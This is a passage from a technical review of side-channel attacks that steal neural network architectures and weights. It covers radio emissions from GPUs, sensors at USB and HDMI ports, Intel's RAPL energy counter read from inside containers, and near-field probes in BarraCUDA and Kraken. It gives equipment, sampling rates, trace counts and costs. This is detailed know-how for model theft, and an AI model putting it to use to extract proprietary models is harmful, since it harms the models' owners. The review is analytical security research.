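Differences in software versions add to the number of set-ups the attacker must cover. Maia and colleagues used the same versions in every experiment, so they didn't measure how much accuracy would fall if the attacker's versions differed from the target's. An attacker can usually read the GPU's model name off the card, but finding the software versions on a locked machine is harder.

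## Reading the architecture from a distance, from ports and from software power meters, 2022 to 2026

Maia and colleagues' sensor had to be within millimetres of the graphics card's power cable, so an attacker usually had to open the computer. Later researchers received a GPU's radio emissions from another room, measured small disturbances at USB and HDMI ports, and used software to read a processor's energy counter. These methods don't require access to the cable, but each has some other requirement.

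### Receiving the memory clock through a wall

In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues described in *CLAIRVOYANCE* what they believed was the first attack to steal a network's design from a modern GPU at a distance. They put an antenna two metres from a computer with an RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card, first in the open and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition. The receiver was a USRP B210 software-defined radio.

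The signal comes from the card's memory clock. When a network starts running, the RTX 2080 switches to a performance level with a memory transfer rate of 13,600 megahertz. The signal appears at one eighth of that rate, 1,700 megahertz, and its strength varies with the memory traffic. Each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, so the changes in strength reveal the sequence of layers.

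Manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to meet limits on radio interference, a technique called spread-spectrum clocking. This spreads the signal's energy over a wider band, so a narrow filter removes part of the signal and a wide one lets in noise. But the variation repeats, and an attacker can learn its pattern from their own card. Liang and colleagues measured how much the wave's phase changed from sample to sample over one repetition, aligned this pattern with the victim's signal, and subtracted the accumulated phase. Most of the energy then fell within 0.4 megahertz, and they could discard everything outside a band 1.4 megahertz wide.

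The researchers read the cleaned traces by eye. A convolution started with high spikes, followed an arc and ended with a gap, while a fully connected layer looked even throughout. Pooling and ReLU were too short to recognise. If a convolution took about half as long as the one before it, the researchers inferred a pooling layer between them. They assumed a ReLU after nearly every convolution because networks are usually designed that way.

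To estimate hyperparameters, they measured how long convolutions with different settings took. The table lists the average duration and standard deviation, in samples, for some of these settings, with an input of 64 channels of 224×224 numbers.

| Filter size and stride | 32 filters | 64 filters | 128 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 1 | 14,192 ± 363 | 27,479 ± 276 | 52,760 ± 247 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 9,658 ± 271 | 10,047 ± 143 | 17,853 ± 277 |
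| 5×5, stride 1 | 64,895 ± 1,108 | 101,470 ± 666 | 197,335 ± 4,470 |
| 5×5, stride 2 | 25,517 ± 190 | 26,150 ± 300 | 47,328 ± 147 |

Most of these durations are far apart, but some are close. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 2, going from 32 to 64 filters adds only 389 samples, and one recording was often not enough to distinguish the two. Liang and colleagues suggest recording several runs in such cases. Averaging 16 runs would shrink the two standard deviations to about 68 and 36 samples, which is enough to distinguish the two filter counts.

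An attacker can't calculate these durations in advance. For an input 96 wide, a 3×3 convolution with 64 filters took 5,411 samples at a stride of 1 and 12,316 at a stride of 2, although the larger stride needs only about a quarter of the multiplications. NVIDIA's library probably chose a slower algorithm for the stride of 2. The attacker therefore has to measure every plausible setting on an identical or similar card.

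Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They give no overall accuracy and describe no test on a network unknown to the person reading the trace. They don't state a sampling rate, but their published spectra are 8 megahertz wide, which suggests about 8 million samples per second. The emissions were strong enough with a single image of 96×96 pixels or more. This is more encouraging for an attacker than any result from the power cable, where Maia and colleagues needed batches of roughly 64 to 96 images. Batches of three 28×28-pixel images were too small.

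### An antenna in a backpack

Xiao and colleagues replaced the human reader with a trained network and extended the range to about six metres. They attacked five consumer cards released between 2020 and 2023: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. Nanowerk (2026) reported that their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a computer security conference.

Xiao and colleagues used the same model of receiver, tuned to 5 gigahertz and taking 8 million samples per second. The memory clocks of all five cards ran above 6 gigahertz, the highest frequency the receiver can tune to, but the emissions cover a wide band, so the same run was detectable anywhere between 5 and 6 gigahertz. They chose 5 gigahertz to avoid WiFi, which typically uses 5.15 to 5.85 gigahertz.

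The source of the card's 5 gigahertz signal is less certain than the source in the earlier attack. Xiao and colleagues name the memory clock, the memory's refresh circuits and the voltage regulators as sources. They model the memory clock as a representative case and show that the signal rises and falls with memory traffic, but they don't separate how much each source contributes.

They tried two antennas, one that receives equally from all sides and a flat panel 20 centimetres square. Either fits in a 20-litre backpack with the receiver. They imagine an attacker dressed as maintenance staff who walks along the corridor outside a company's office. The attacker sends nothing to the network and waits for it to run. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

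At this range the raw signal is mostly noise. The researchers first replace spikes with the median of the surrounding 0.1 milliseconds, then rescale the trace so that distance doesn't change its overall level. Next they average each block of 800 samples, which leaves 10,000 values per second. If the noise is independent from sample to sample, averaging reduces it by a factor of √800, or about 28. A final filter replaces each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours. This removes any spike that lasts for one value, so it can also remove a step much shorter than 0.2 milliseconds.

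### Learning from memory records first

A classifier for this task needs many labelled examples. A 100-layer network built from only five types of layer has 5¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10⁷⁰, possible layer sequences. The same layer can also produce different signals, because the library may compute a convolution by matrix multiplication in one place and by a Fourier transform in another. Recording and labelling enough radio traces would take a very long time.

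Xiao and colleagues noticed that records of the GPU's memory traffic have nearly the same shape as the cleaned radio signal. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight, can produce these records automatically, with each moment labelled, on a computer the attacker controls. The researchers trained their classifier on memory records from 2,300 networks and then adjusted it with radio traces from only 260 others. Leaving out the memory records reduced the share of correctly labelled samples from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. The attacker needs memory records only from their own card, whereas an earlier attack by Hu and colleagues relied on the victim's memory traffic, which required a tap on the victim's wires.

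The classifier is a transformer, a type of network that compares every part of a sequence with every other part. It uses the whole trace to label each sample, whereas Maia and colleagues' classifier used 2.7 milliseconds of the trace at a time. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length, so the classifier first shortens the trace by a factor of 20, which cuts the comparisons by a factor of 400. It later expands the trace again to label every sample. Eleven smaller predictors estimate the hyperparameters. Each produces an estimate for every sample in a layer, and the most common estimate is used for that layer.

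### How well it worked, and where it failed

The classifier labelled 97.6 percent of samples correctly and got 94.0 percent of hyperparameters right on 260 test networks recorded one metre from the five cards. The hyperparameters of recurrent LSTM layers were the hardest, with 78.3 percent correct, because the GPU runs each layer as many brief operations.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Maia and colleagues' classifier on the same denoised radio signals. It labelled 87.1 percent of samples correctly, but its normalized edit distance was 0.49, compared with 0.14 for the new classifier. The older classifier had achieved 0.118 with signals from the power cable, on a different set of networks. That earlier result evidently depended much on the cleaner cable signal.

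A distance of 0.14 still means 14 corrections per 100 steps, so the researchers' claim to reconstruct "complete" architectures is too strong. The average distance was 0.046 for versions of AlexNet and 0.20 for ResNet-101. ResNet-101 has roughly 340 steps, so the attacker's list would need about 70 corrections. An attacker who recognised the family could use its standard design to make many of these corrections, but that wouldn't work for a network that doesn't resemble any published design.

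The next table shows how well the attack on the RTX 3060 Ti worked under different conditions. In the last three rows, the attacker's preparation varies instead of the surroundings.

| Condition | Samples labelled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy WiFi router one metre from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
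| Trained on PyTorch, victim runs TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on an RTX 3070 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Trained on an RTX 4060 Ti | 60.3% | 63.4% |

A wall made little difference. Distance mattered more, and at seven metres the classifier labelled only 42.3 percent of samples correctly. Xiao and colleagues consider the attack effective up to six metres, and in a preliminary experiment it worked from more than ten metres with a dish antenna. They don't give an edit distance for the longer ranges. At five metres, the classifier labelled about the same share of samples correctly as the older classifier did at one metre. The older classifier's edit distance there was 0.49, so the list of steps from five metres may well contain many mistakes.

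Training on the wrong software or the wrong generation of card reduced accuracy more than a concrete wall did. When the researchers trained on one card and tested on another, accuracy averaged 91.6 percent within the RTX 30 series but only 70.5 percent between the 30 and 40 series. They take this as evidence that the attack is feasible without an identical card. That is reasonable within a series, but a classifier that mislabels 30 percent of samples is unlikely to recover a usable list of steps. Training on both PyTorch and TensorFlow solved the software problem, raising accuracy on TensorFlow to 95.0 percent. An attacker in a corridor can't see which card is in use, so they would have to train on many combinations or identify the card some other way.

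The attacker doesn't need to know the input size or batch size, both of which Maia and colleagues had to know to estimate hyperparameters. But Xiao and colleagues chose each from five options, and every batch contained at least 64 images. They didn't test a camera or car that processes one image at a time, so Liang and colleagues' single-image recordings remain the best evidence for that case.

### What counts as an unseen architecture

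None of the test networks appeared in the training set. Some were versions of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT (a language model from 2018), with layers added, removed or resized, and others were random combinations of common layers. The classifier can therefore handle new arrangements, but only of layer types and hyperparameter values that were in its training data. Xiao and colleagues say it has difficulty with unusual designs, such as filters with an even width. Fixing this requires more training examples, which are fairly easy to make from memory records.

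Xiao and colleagues also tried software that merges consecutive steps, such as an addition and a ReLU, into one GPU kernel. Maia and colleagues had expected a classifier trained without merged steps to fail on them. Xiao and colleagues added labels for the merged steps and report little loss of accuracy, apart from some confusion over batch normalization, but give no figures.

Like Maia and colleagues, they retrained the recovered designs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the originals. A more informative test was whether altered images made on the copies fooled the originals. Images made on the rebuilt AlexNet fooled the original 44 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for images made on the best of the other standard architectures. For a vision transformer, the figures were 59 and 20 percent. For ResNet-101, both were 56 percent, so an attacker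 who guessed ResNet-34 would have done just as well.

### Choosing from a list of known networks

Many owners don't design their own networks, and if the victim runs a well-known one, the attacker only has to identify it. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, which Horváth and colleagues published in 2024 separately from their review of the field, tests this attack. They recorded the electromagnetic emissions of the GPU in a Jetson Nano, the small computer that Chmielewski and Weissbart had attacked, while it ran 15 popular image networks, including versions of EfficientNet, MobileNet and NASNet. The emissions differed enough to tell the networks apart. The attacker has to be next to the device and to have profiled all 15 candidates beforehand.

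Choosing among 15 candidate architectures takes about 3.9 bits of information (log₂ 15). Specifying a sequence of 100 layers, each one of five types, takes about 232 bits (100 × log₂ 5), not counting hyperparameters. A classifier that only names the architecture can combine all the thousands of samples in a trace, and total running time alone may rule out most of the candidates.

Layer errors also matter less when the attacker only has to pick the network from a known set. Suppose a classifier identifies each of 100 layers correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors. It would get the entire sequence right in only about 5 percent of cases. But a sequence with three wrong layers is usually still much closer to the true network than to any of the other 14, so the attacker would pick the right name. The attacker can then look up every hyperparameter and connection in the published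 design, including details that may not show up in a trace, such as the targets of skip connections.

As in Xiang and colleagues' attack on the Raspberry Pi, this attack would still label a network outside the list as one of those on it. Choosing from a list is therefore most useful when the victim uses an already public architecture and the attacker wants to learn which one.

### USB and HDMI ports

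Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, kept the current sensor but moved it outside the computer. Their attacker, someone like an office cleaner, can reach the machine but can't log in, and plugs a small device into a port at the back.

A computer's components share one power supply. When the GPU suddenly draws more current, the supply takes a moment to adjust, and the voltage at other components changes slightly. The device draws a current from the port and measures how it varies. A USB 2.0 port normally provides up to 500 milliamperes at 5 volts. If the voltage briefly dropped by 1 percent, the current through a resistor drawing the full 500 milliamperes would fall by 5 milliamperes.

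The sensor is a SparkFun ACS723, which detects the magnetic field of the current passing through it. An Arduino, a small hobbyist computer, reads it up to 350,000 times per second. The USB version does not use the data connections, and the HDMI version imitates a display, so the operating system shows no warning. In the laboratory, the readings were sent over a wire, but a real attacker could use Bluetooth or WiFi.

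From these readings, Arefin and Serwadda trained classifiers to identify which family of network the GPU was running and, in another experiment, which video clip it was displaying. This is much less detailed than the list of steps that Maia and colleagues recovered, even though Arefin and Serwadda sampled seven times as fast. The limit is the path between the GPU and the port, because the power supply is designed to smooth out the changes that the attacker wants to see. The remaining signal is mostly short disturbances when the load changes, so a steady difference in power between two long steps would be hard to detect.

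As with the Jetson Nano study, the attacker needs labelled recordings of every family they hope to recognise. They also have to touch the computer, but they don't have to open it or carry an antenna, and they can leave the device behind.

### The processor's own energy counter

Some attackers can run software on the victim's machine and so don't need a sensor. Intel processors since the Sandy Bridge generation of 2011 include an energy counter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which programs use to manage power. It gives separate readings for parts such as the processor cores and main memory.

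Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this counter in *DeepTheft* to recover the architecture of networks running on the processor itself, an Intel Xeon W-2123. The attack doesn't apply to a network on a separate graphics card, because the core and memory readings don't include the card's power. Companies run some networks on ordinary processors to save money, and Amazon, Google and Alibaba all offer this.

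Linux used to let any program read the counter. After researchers showed that the readings could reveal cryptographic keys, Linux began returning only zeros to users other than root, the administrator account. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which share one operating system but are isolated from one another. Gao and colleagues found that a program in a container could still read the counter in version 20.10.18 of Docker, a widely used container system. They reported the problem to Docker in July 2023, and Docker's security team acknowledged it and planned a fix.

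The attacker can be anywhere in the world, but must get a container onto the same physical machine as the victim and be able to send the victim's network a batch of images. They also need a similar processor for profiling.

Gao and colleagues could also read the counter on some virtual machines rented from Amazon. These were all large "8xlarge" types, and the smaller types they tried blocked access. A machine that size presumably takes up much of a physical server, which leaves less room for a victim on the same server. On one of these machines, the researchers recorded a trace that looked similar to one from their laboratory, but they didn't carry out the full attack there.

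### Why a thousand readings per second were enough

Gao and colleagues got 1,000 readings per second from the counter, about a fiftieth of Maia and colleagues' rate. They still labelled 99.26 percent of samples correctly from one trace per network, and the average edit distance was only 0.0025. They tested 1,152 networks with up to 152 layers, each at five input sizes.

Despite its low sampling rate, the recorder gave the attacker more samples per layer than Maia and colleagues had. Each layer took a long time because the processor is slow and the batches contained 64 to 256 images. The layer segments that the researchers passed to their hyperparameter estimators averaged 1,024 samples, or about one second, whereas Maia and colleagues had about 240 samples for an average convolution on the Titan V.

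Short layers were still a problem, and some fully connected layers produced only one or two samples. So few samples tend to have little effect on how a standard classifier is trained, so Gao and colleagues added a second penalty that weights every layer equally instead of every sample. For each layer, this penalty adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct type. A two-sample layer with an average probability of 0.1 therefore adds the same penalty as a 2,000-sample layer with the same average.

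They also changed the classifier, combining a bidirectional LSTM like Maia and colleagues' with a U-Net, which shrinks the trace to capture its overall shape and then restores the detail. When they trained on only 500 networks, the edit distance was 0.04, rising to 0.16 without the second penalty and to 0.46 with the LSTM alone. The last figure matches their result for Maia and colleagues' published code on the same traces, which suggests that the older classifier works well only on signals with sharp boundaries between steps.

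To find the number of filters in a convolution, which Maia and colleagues' published scores leave out, the attack estimates the amount of work and solves for the unknown:

work = (input channels × k²) × (filters × output height × output width) × batch size

Here k is the filter width. Suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 3×3 filters, an output of 56×56 and a batch of 64 images. Each filter then needs about 116 million multiplications. If the total estimated from the trace is 16 billion, the layer has about 138 filters, which the attack rounds to the nearest power of two, 128. The attack identified the number of filters correctly about 99 percent of the time. Rounding corrects estimates that are up to 41 percent too high or 29 percent too low, but it always gives the wrong number for a layer with 96 or 192 filters. The test networks used only powers of two, so the 99 percent figure doesn't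 cover such layers.

Training on the Xeon and attacking a different Intel processor, an i7-4710MQ, raised the edit distance to 0.40. Adding traces from 100 networks on the second processor lowered it to 0.02, so an attacker can adapt to a new processor with fairly little extra data. A web server running on the same machine increased the distance from 0.02 to 0.05, and combining three recordings of each network reduced it to 0.03.

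Restricting access to the energy counter doesn't fully stop the leak, because processors adjust their clock frequency to their power use, and reading the frequency requires no special permission. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment outside a container with 1,000 frequency readings per second and got an edit distance of about 0.01.

Arefin and Serwadda describe a second RAPL attack that copied two small networks: a five-layer fully connected network and LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. The networks ran on the processor with Intel's oneDNN library, and the attack used differences in power during the ReLU steps. A ReLU outputs zero until its input becomes positive. For a neuron that computes wx + b, the ReLU switches on at x = −b/w, so an attacker who varies x and detects the switch learns the ratio of the bias to the weight. The attacker must be able to choose the network's inputs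 and read the RAPL counter.

GPUs also have software power meters, such as NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. Arefin and Serwadda cite work that used its power readings to infer the architecture of networks running on a data-centre card, the P100, and a workstation card, the P4000. The attacker needs permission to run nvidia-smi on the victim's machine, and its readings are much less frequent than RAPL's.

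### What disappears at lower sampling rates

The table compares the sampling rates by how many samples each would take during a step, using three step lengths from earlier experiments: the average convolution or similar step on the Titan V (5.2 milliseconds), the average activation on the same card (0.64 milliseconds), and the ReLU that Chmielewski and Weissbart timed on the Jetson Nano (33.5 microseconds).

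| Samples per second | Example | Convolution | Activation | Short ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | Radio receiver (Xiao and colleagues) | 41,600 | 5,120 | 268 |
| 350,000 | Port sensor (Arefin and Serwadda) | 1,820 | 224 | 12 |
| 47,000 | Cable sensor (Maia and colleagues) | 244 | 30 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | Radio signal after averaging (Xiao and colleagues) | 52 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | RAPL (Gao and colleagues) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
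| 50 | GPU telemetry | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Reducing the sampling rate from 8 million to 10,000 samples per second loses very little of the information needed to recognise layers. The radio receiver needs the high rate to capture a wide band of frequencies, but Xiao and colleagues then reduce it without losing the long steps. Gargiulo and Kulp similarly found that keeping one in every 256 of their ten million samples per second, or about 39,000, barely affected how well they could tell training, inference and other work apart. The lower rate loses fine detail within a step and any step that lasts less than a few samples. This affects small networks most, since they may consist mainly of such short steps.

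At 1,000 samples per second, an average GPU activation would fit between two readings. An energy counter adds up all the energy used since the last reading, so it would combine the activation's energy with that of neighbouring steps. The attacker might see that a group of steps used more energy than usual without knowing which step was responsible. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because their steps ran on a slower chip. An attack on a GPU at that sampling rate is unlikely to be as accurate unless the batches are enormous.

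A sensor that takes tens of readings per second is too slow to distinguish even a single convolution. It takes only about six readings during an entire run of 0.12 seconds, the average that Xiao and colleagues recorded. The attacker can still compare the average power and total duration of many runs, which may be enough to identify the network from a short list of candidates. Newer, faster GPUs shorten each step, so a sensor with a fixed sampling rate reveals less about the same network.

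## Extracting weights from GPUs, 2023 to 2026

Attacks from a distance or through ports recovered network designs from GPUs, but no weights. To get the weights, researchers returned to probes that almost touch the hardware and to correlation analysis, which Batina and colleagues had used on microcontrollers in 2019. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first extraction of weights from a GPU, and its conference version appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues then attacked Tensor Cores, the GPU's specialised units for multiplying matrices, which most large networks now rely on.

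### Guessing one weight at a time

A 3×3 filter on a colour image multiplies 27 inputs by 27 weights and adds up the products. Nobody could guess all 27 weights together, since 27 16-bit numbers have 2⁴³² possible combinations. But a GPU can't add 27 products in one instruction. It adds one or a few at a time to a running total, or partial sum:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is the weight that multiplies it, and sⱼ₋₁ is the previous total, which starts at zero. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate sⱼ₋₁, so wⱼ is the only unknown. They find it by correlation analysis, predicting how many bits flip when sⱼ overwrites sⱼ₋₁ for each candidate value of wⱼ. They then move on to the next weight.

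The attacker also has to know the order in which the GPU adds the products. NVIDIA doesn't publish the code of TensorRT, its software for running trained networks, so Horvath and colleagues disassembled the programs it produced. For 16-bit weights, one instruction does two multiplications and adds the products to two separate totals, so each change in a total depends on only one weight. For 8-bit weights, one instruction does four multiplications and adds all four products to the same total. The attacker may then have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations instead of the 256 possible values of a single weight.

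### The BarraCUDA set-up

The researchers attacked two small NVIDIA computers. The Jetson Nano, which Chmielewski and Weissbart had also studied, has 128 cores in one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a block of cores with its own schedulers and memory. The newer Jetson Orin Nano has 1,024 cores in eight SMs.

They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan, and placed a Langer near-field probe between capacitors beside each chip. The oscilloscope took 10 billion readings per second. They needed at least 5 billion to see any leakage, and 20 billion brought no improvement. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and owns an identical board for profiling.

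A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano contains 400,000 readings, and the attacker has to find the few that depend on a given weight. On the profiling board, the researchers recorded one set of traces with that weight fixed and another with it changing at random. They compared the two sets at every point using a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its expected random error. They treated a result above 4.5 or below -4.5 as a likely leak. About 30,000 traces were enough to locate the readings that depend on a weight. The attack itself needs far more traces because it has to determine which of thousands of possible values the weight has.

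Because the GPU's timing varies, the researchers shifted each trace until a reference pattern near the relevant moment lined up. They also tried a method that stretches and compresses the whole trace, but it weakened the signal, so they used it only to locate the leaks.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, with random rather than trained weights. For 16-bit weights, the attack was limited to candidate values between −5 and 5. That range still includes 35,330 of the 65,536 possible bit patterns, because floating-point numbers are most closely spaced near zero.

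On the Jetson Nano, some weights needed many more traces than others, but 20 million were enough for every weight the researchers tested. One bias took about 5 million. Each trace contained 400,000 readings. Recording took ten days, aligning the traces took another one or two, and the analysis then took six minutes per weight. When the correct candidate value ranks first, the attacker has recovered all 16 bits of the weight.

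The signal was very weak. In a talk also titled *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) showed correlation charts whose highest axis marks were only 0.01 to 0.02. In the toy example with six readings, the right guess reached a correlation of 0.98.

The 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano were easier to extract, needing 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. Recording the traces took a day, and aligning them took another. The researchers made this possible by using a first layer with only one input channel, so that each running total changed by one weight at a time.

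They also attacked a separate fully connected layer with 512 neurons and 784 inputs. Each instruction in this layer combined four weights, so they set three of every four inputs to zero and recovered one weight at a time. All 512 neurons receive the same inputs, so they used the same traces for every neuron. Unlike the attack on 16-bit weights, this attack requires the attacker to be able to choose the inputs.

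The attack on the Orin Nano did not recover the biases or the second convolutional layer's weights. The biases are 32-bit numbers even when the weights have only 8 bits, so each has 4.3 billion candidates. The second layer has many input channels, so its weights come in groups of four. An attacker could wait for traces in which three of the four inputs are zero, which ReLU makes fairly common, or calculate images that produce such zeros. The researchers didn't test either approach.

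Larger batches hardly interfered with the attack. Increasing the batch size from one image to 16 raised the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough because the GPU runs only a limited number of threads at once while the others wait. Recording and aligning the traces took five days.

BarraCUDA lists 9,564 extracted weights and biases on the Jetson Nano and 316 on the Orin Nano, but it gives detailed results for only a few of them, so it is less clear how many were correct. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom had worked on BarraCUDA, later simulated the Jetson Nano attack on 1,152 weights, with 864 in the first layer and 288 in the second. They raised the simulated noise until the success rate was consistent with BarraCUDA's results, relying partly on information from the BarraCUDA team. At that noise level, the simulated attack recovered 85.76 percent of first-layer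 weights and 76.39 percent of second-layer weights exactly. The totals of 9,564 and 1,152 may differ because the network was changed, but the percentages suggest that not every weight BarraCUDA lists as extracted was correct.

### Tensor Cores and a map of the chip

Kraken's near-field attack also targeted the Orin Nano, but ran its GPU at 920 megahertz instead of 625. The chip is mounted upside down, so removing the heatsink exposes the back of its silicon. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Horvath and colleagues could photograph the circuits through it. The image showed 16 SMs, each split into four parts with a Tensor Core in each part. Eight of the SMs work in this product. They placed a Langer probe at or near one of the four parts of an SM and took 20 billion readings per second.

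The network had two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3×3 8-bit weights. The attack targeted the first layer and recovered all 288 of its weights.

The Tensor Core instruction in this layer multiplies a 16×16 block of inputs by a 16×8 block of weights. The 16 rows of inputs come from different positions in the image, and the eight columns of weights belong to different filters, so one instruction updates 128 running totals. Each total could depend on up to 16 weights, but in this network it depended on four. The researchers again set three of the four inputs to zero to recover one 8-bit weight at a time. Without control of the inputs, an attacker would have to guess 32 bits at once and probably need more traces.

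### Modelling a whole warp

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which carry out the same instruction together. BarraCUDA predicted the bit flips caused by one thread and treated everything else as noise. But much of that noise is predictable, because while one thread multiplies a weight by one input, others in the warp multiply the same weight by other inputs that the attacker also knows.

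Kraken's warp-level model adds up the predictions for all 16 totals that depend on the weight:

P = Σ HD(old totalᵢ, new totalᵢ), for i from 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip. The attacker still tries only 256 values for the weight, but each guess now accounts for 16 times as many register updates. If all 16 vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation rises fourfold (√16) and the number of traces needed falls to about a sixteenth. The gain may be smaller in practice if the updates happen at slightly different moments or the probe picks up some better than others.

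In their 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues had already listed modeling several threads as a possible improvement, and noted that it requires knowing more about how the threads load their inputs.

### Combining several moments

The GPU uses each weight many times during a run, at different positions in the image. Kraken's higher-order attack combines readings from two or three of these moments. For two readings t₁ and t₂, it calculates (t₁ + t₂)² and correlates the result with the sum of the two predictions. Kraken uses the square because it worked best in its experiments.

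The method comes from attacks on cryptographic chips. Those chips split a secret into random parts so that no single moment reveals it. In an ordinary neural network, each moment already reveals something about the weight, so the only reason to combine moments is to reduce the number of traces needed.

Adding two readings may not help much, because it also adds their noise. If the two predictions vary independently and the attacker simply adds everything, signal and noise grow at the same rate and the correlation stays the same. The correlation improves if the predictions rise and fall together, for example because the same input value appears at both positions. Analysing each moment separately and then combining the scores would help in either case. Horvath and colleagues mention such a method but leave it to future work.

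### How large was the improvement?

*Kraken* gives two different averages for the number of traces the warp-level attack needs, 300,000 and 100,000, and compares the smaller one with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed. BarraCUDA did need millions for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano, but it averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. On the same board and with weights of the same size, the warp-level attack therefore needs a third as many traces as BarraCUDA if the lower average is correct, and the same number if the higher one is.

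Kraken attacked a harder target, with a clock almost 50 percent faster and more arithmetic happening at once. It reports no results for the single-thread model on the Tensor Core traces, so readers can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new target.

Combining three moments gave the best result, recovering one weight after about 10,000 traces in a single example, a thirtieth of BarraCUDA's average. The researchers recorded the examples for two and three moments over different SMs. The probe's position clearly mattered, because not every SM leaked every weight, and it may explain part of the difference between the two examples.

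| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the GPU | General-purpose cores | General-purpose cores | Tensor Cores |
| Clock | 920 megahertz | 625 megahertz | 920 megahertz |
| Sensor | Near-field probe between capacitors beside the chip | Near-field probe between capacitors beside the chip | Near-field probe over the bare chip |
| Readings per second | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
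| Attacker needs | Architecture, inputs, identical board | The same, plus chosen inputs where weights come in groups | Architecture, chosen inputs, board for profiling |
| Size of weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Reported as recovered | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers | 316 values from one layer | 288 weights from one layer |

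All of these attacks need far more traces than the 263 that Fillo and colleagues used to recover a weight from a microcontroller. The microcontroller multiplied in software, using a series of simple integer instructions, so each multiplication took many clock cycles, with no parallel threads to hide it.

### From 288 weights to a billion

A model with a billion weights has about 3.5 million times as many as the layer Kraken recovered. Analysis time grows in proportion to the number of weights, but recording time doesn't, because one trace can cover every weight the GPU uses while the oscilloscope is running. At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per 8-bit weight, analyzing a billion weights would take about 9,500 years on one graphics card. The filters within a layer are independent, so an attacker could divide the work, and 10,000 cards would need about a year.

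In their 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated that analysing a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000 at five minutes per weight. That implies a price of about 13 cents per hour for each card, far below the $2.16 that Qaiss and colleagues used, based on a rental price of $17.27 per hour for eight comparable cards. At the higher price, analysing 5 million weights would cost about $900,000, and a billion about $180 million. *Kraken* puts the cost of training a network at up to tens of millions of dollars, so extracting a billion weights would cost more than training the network.

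Better software could lower these figures considerably. BarraCUDA took almost as long to analyse an 8-bit weight with 256 candidates as a 16-bit weight with 35,330, so much of the time probably went into handling the traces rather than testing candidates. Kraken's best example needed far fewer traces. Even a thirtyfold improvement would leave about 320 years of work for one card.

### Stealing only the fine-tuning

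Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker often doesn't need most of the weights. Many developers start from a model whose weights are public and adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave each original weight matrix W unchanged and learn a correction made from two thin matrices, so that the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 2,048×2,048 matrix, with about 4.2 million weights. If B is 2,048×8 and A is 8×2,048, the correction has only 32,768 weights across the two matrices. *Kraken* gives no total for a real model, but a developer who corrected two such matrices in each of 16 layers would train about 1.05 million new weights.

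A million weights is a thousandth of a billion-weight model, but about 3,600 times as many as Kraken recovered. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take about ten years on one GPU or five weeks on 100, and cost roughly $190,000 at the higher rental price. A company or government could afford that if the fine-tuned model were valuable enough.

The larger obstacle is that the near-field attack relied on setting most inputs to zero. A language model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't choose which numbers reach the first set of weights. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that chosen-input attacks won't work on such models. They say an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which they haven't done.

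Developers can also add BA to W before deployment, so the chip processes only W′. The attacker would then have to recover entries of W′ and subtract the public values of W. In principle they don't need every entry, because eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of BA determine the rest. But BA is often small compared with W, and rounding W′ to 16 or 8 bits can erase part of BA.

### How errors spread

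Errors in one layer's weights carry over to the next, which Horváth and colleagues described in their 2024 review as noise that builds up. If a value in the second layer combines 27 values from the first, each with an independent error of variance σ², its error has a variance of about 27σ².

In simulations, DenseNet-121 tolerated larger random errors in its weights than MobileNet did, although it has 121 layers to MobileNet's 27, so depth isn't the only factor. Its accuracy stayed above 80 percent with a correlation of only 0.997. These simulations didn't imitate the process of extracting the weights.

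Qaiss and colleagues simulated weight extraction in 16-bit arithmetic. They gave the attacker noise-free traces that contained the exact number of flipped bits. An attacker can recover an AES encryption key from fewer than ten such traces, but even 150,000 weren't enough to recover every weight exactly in a small eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

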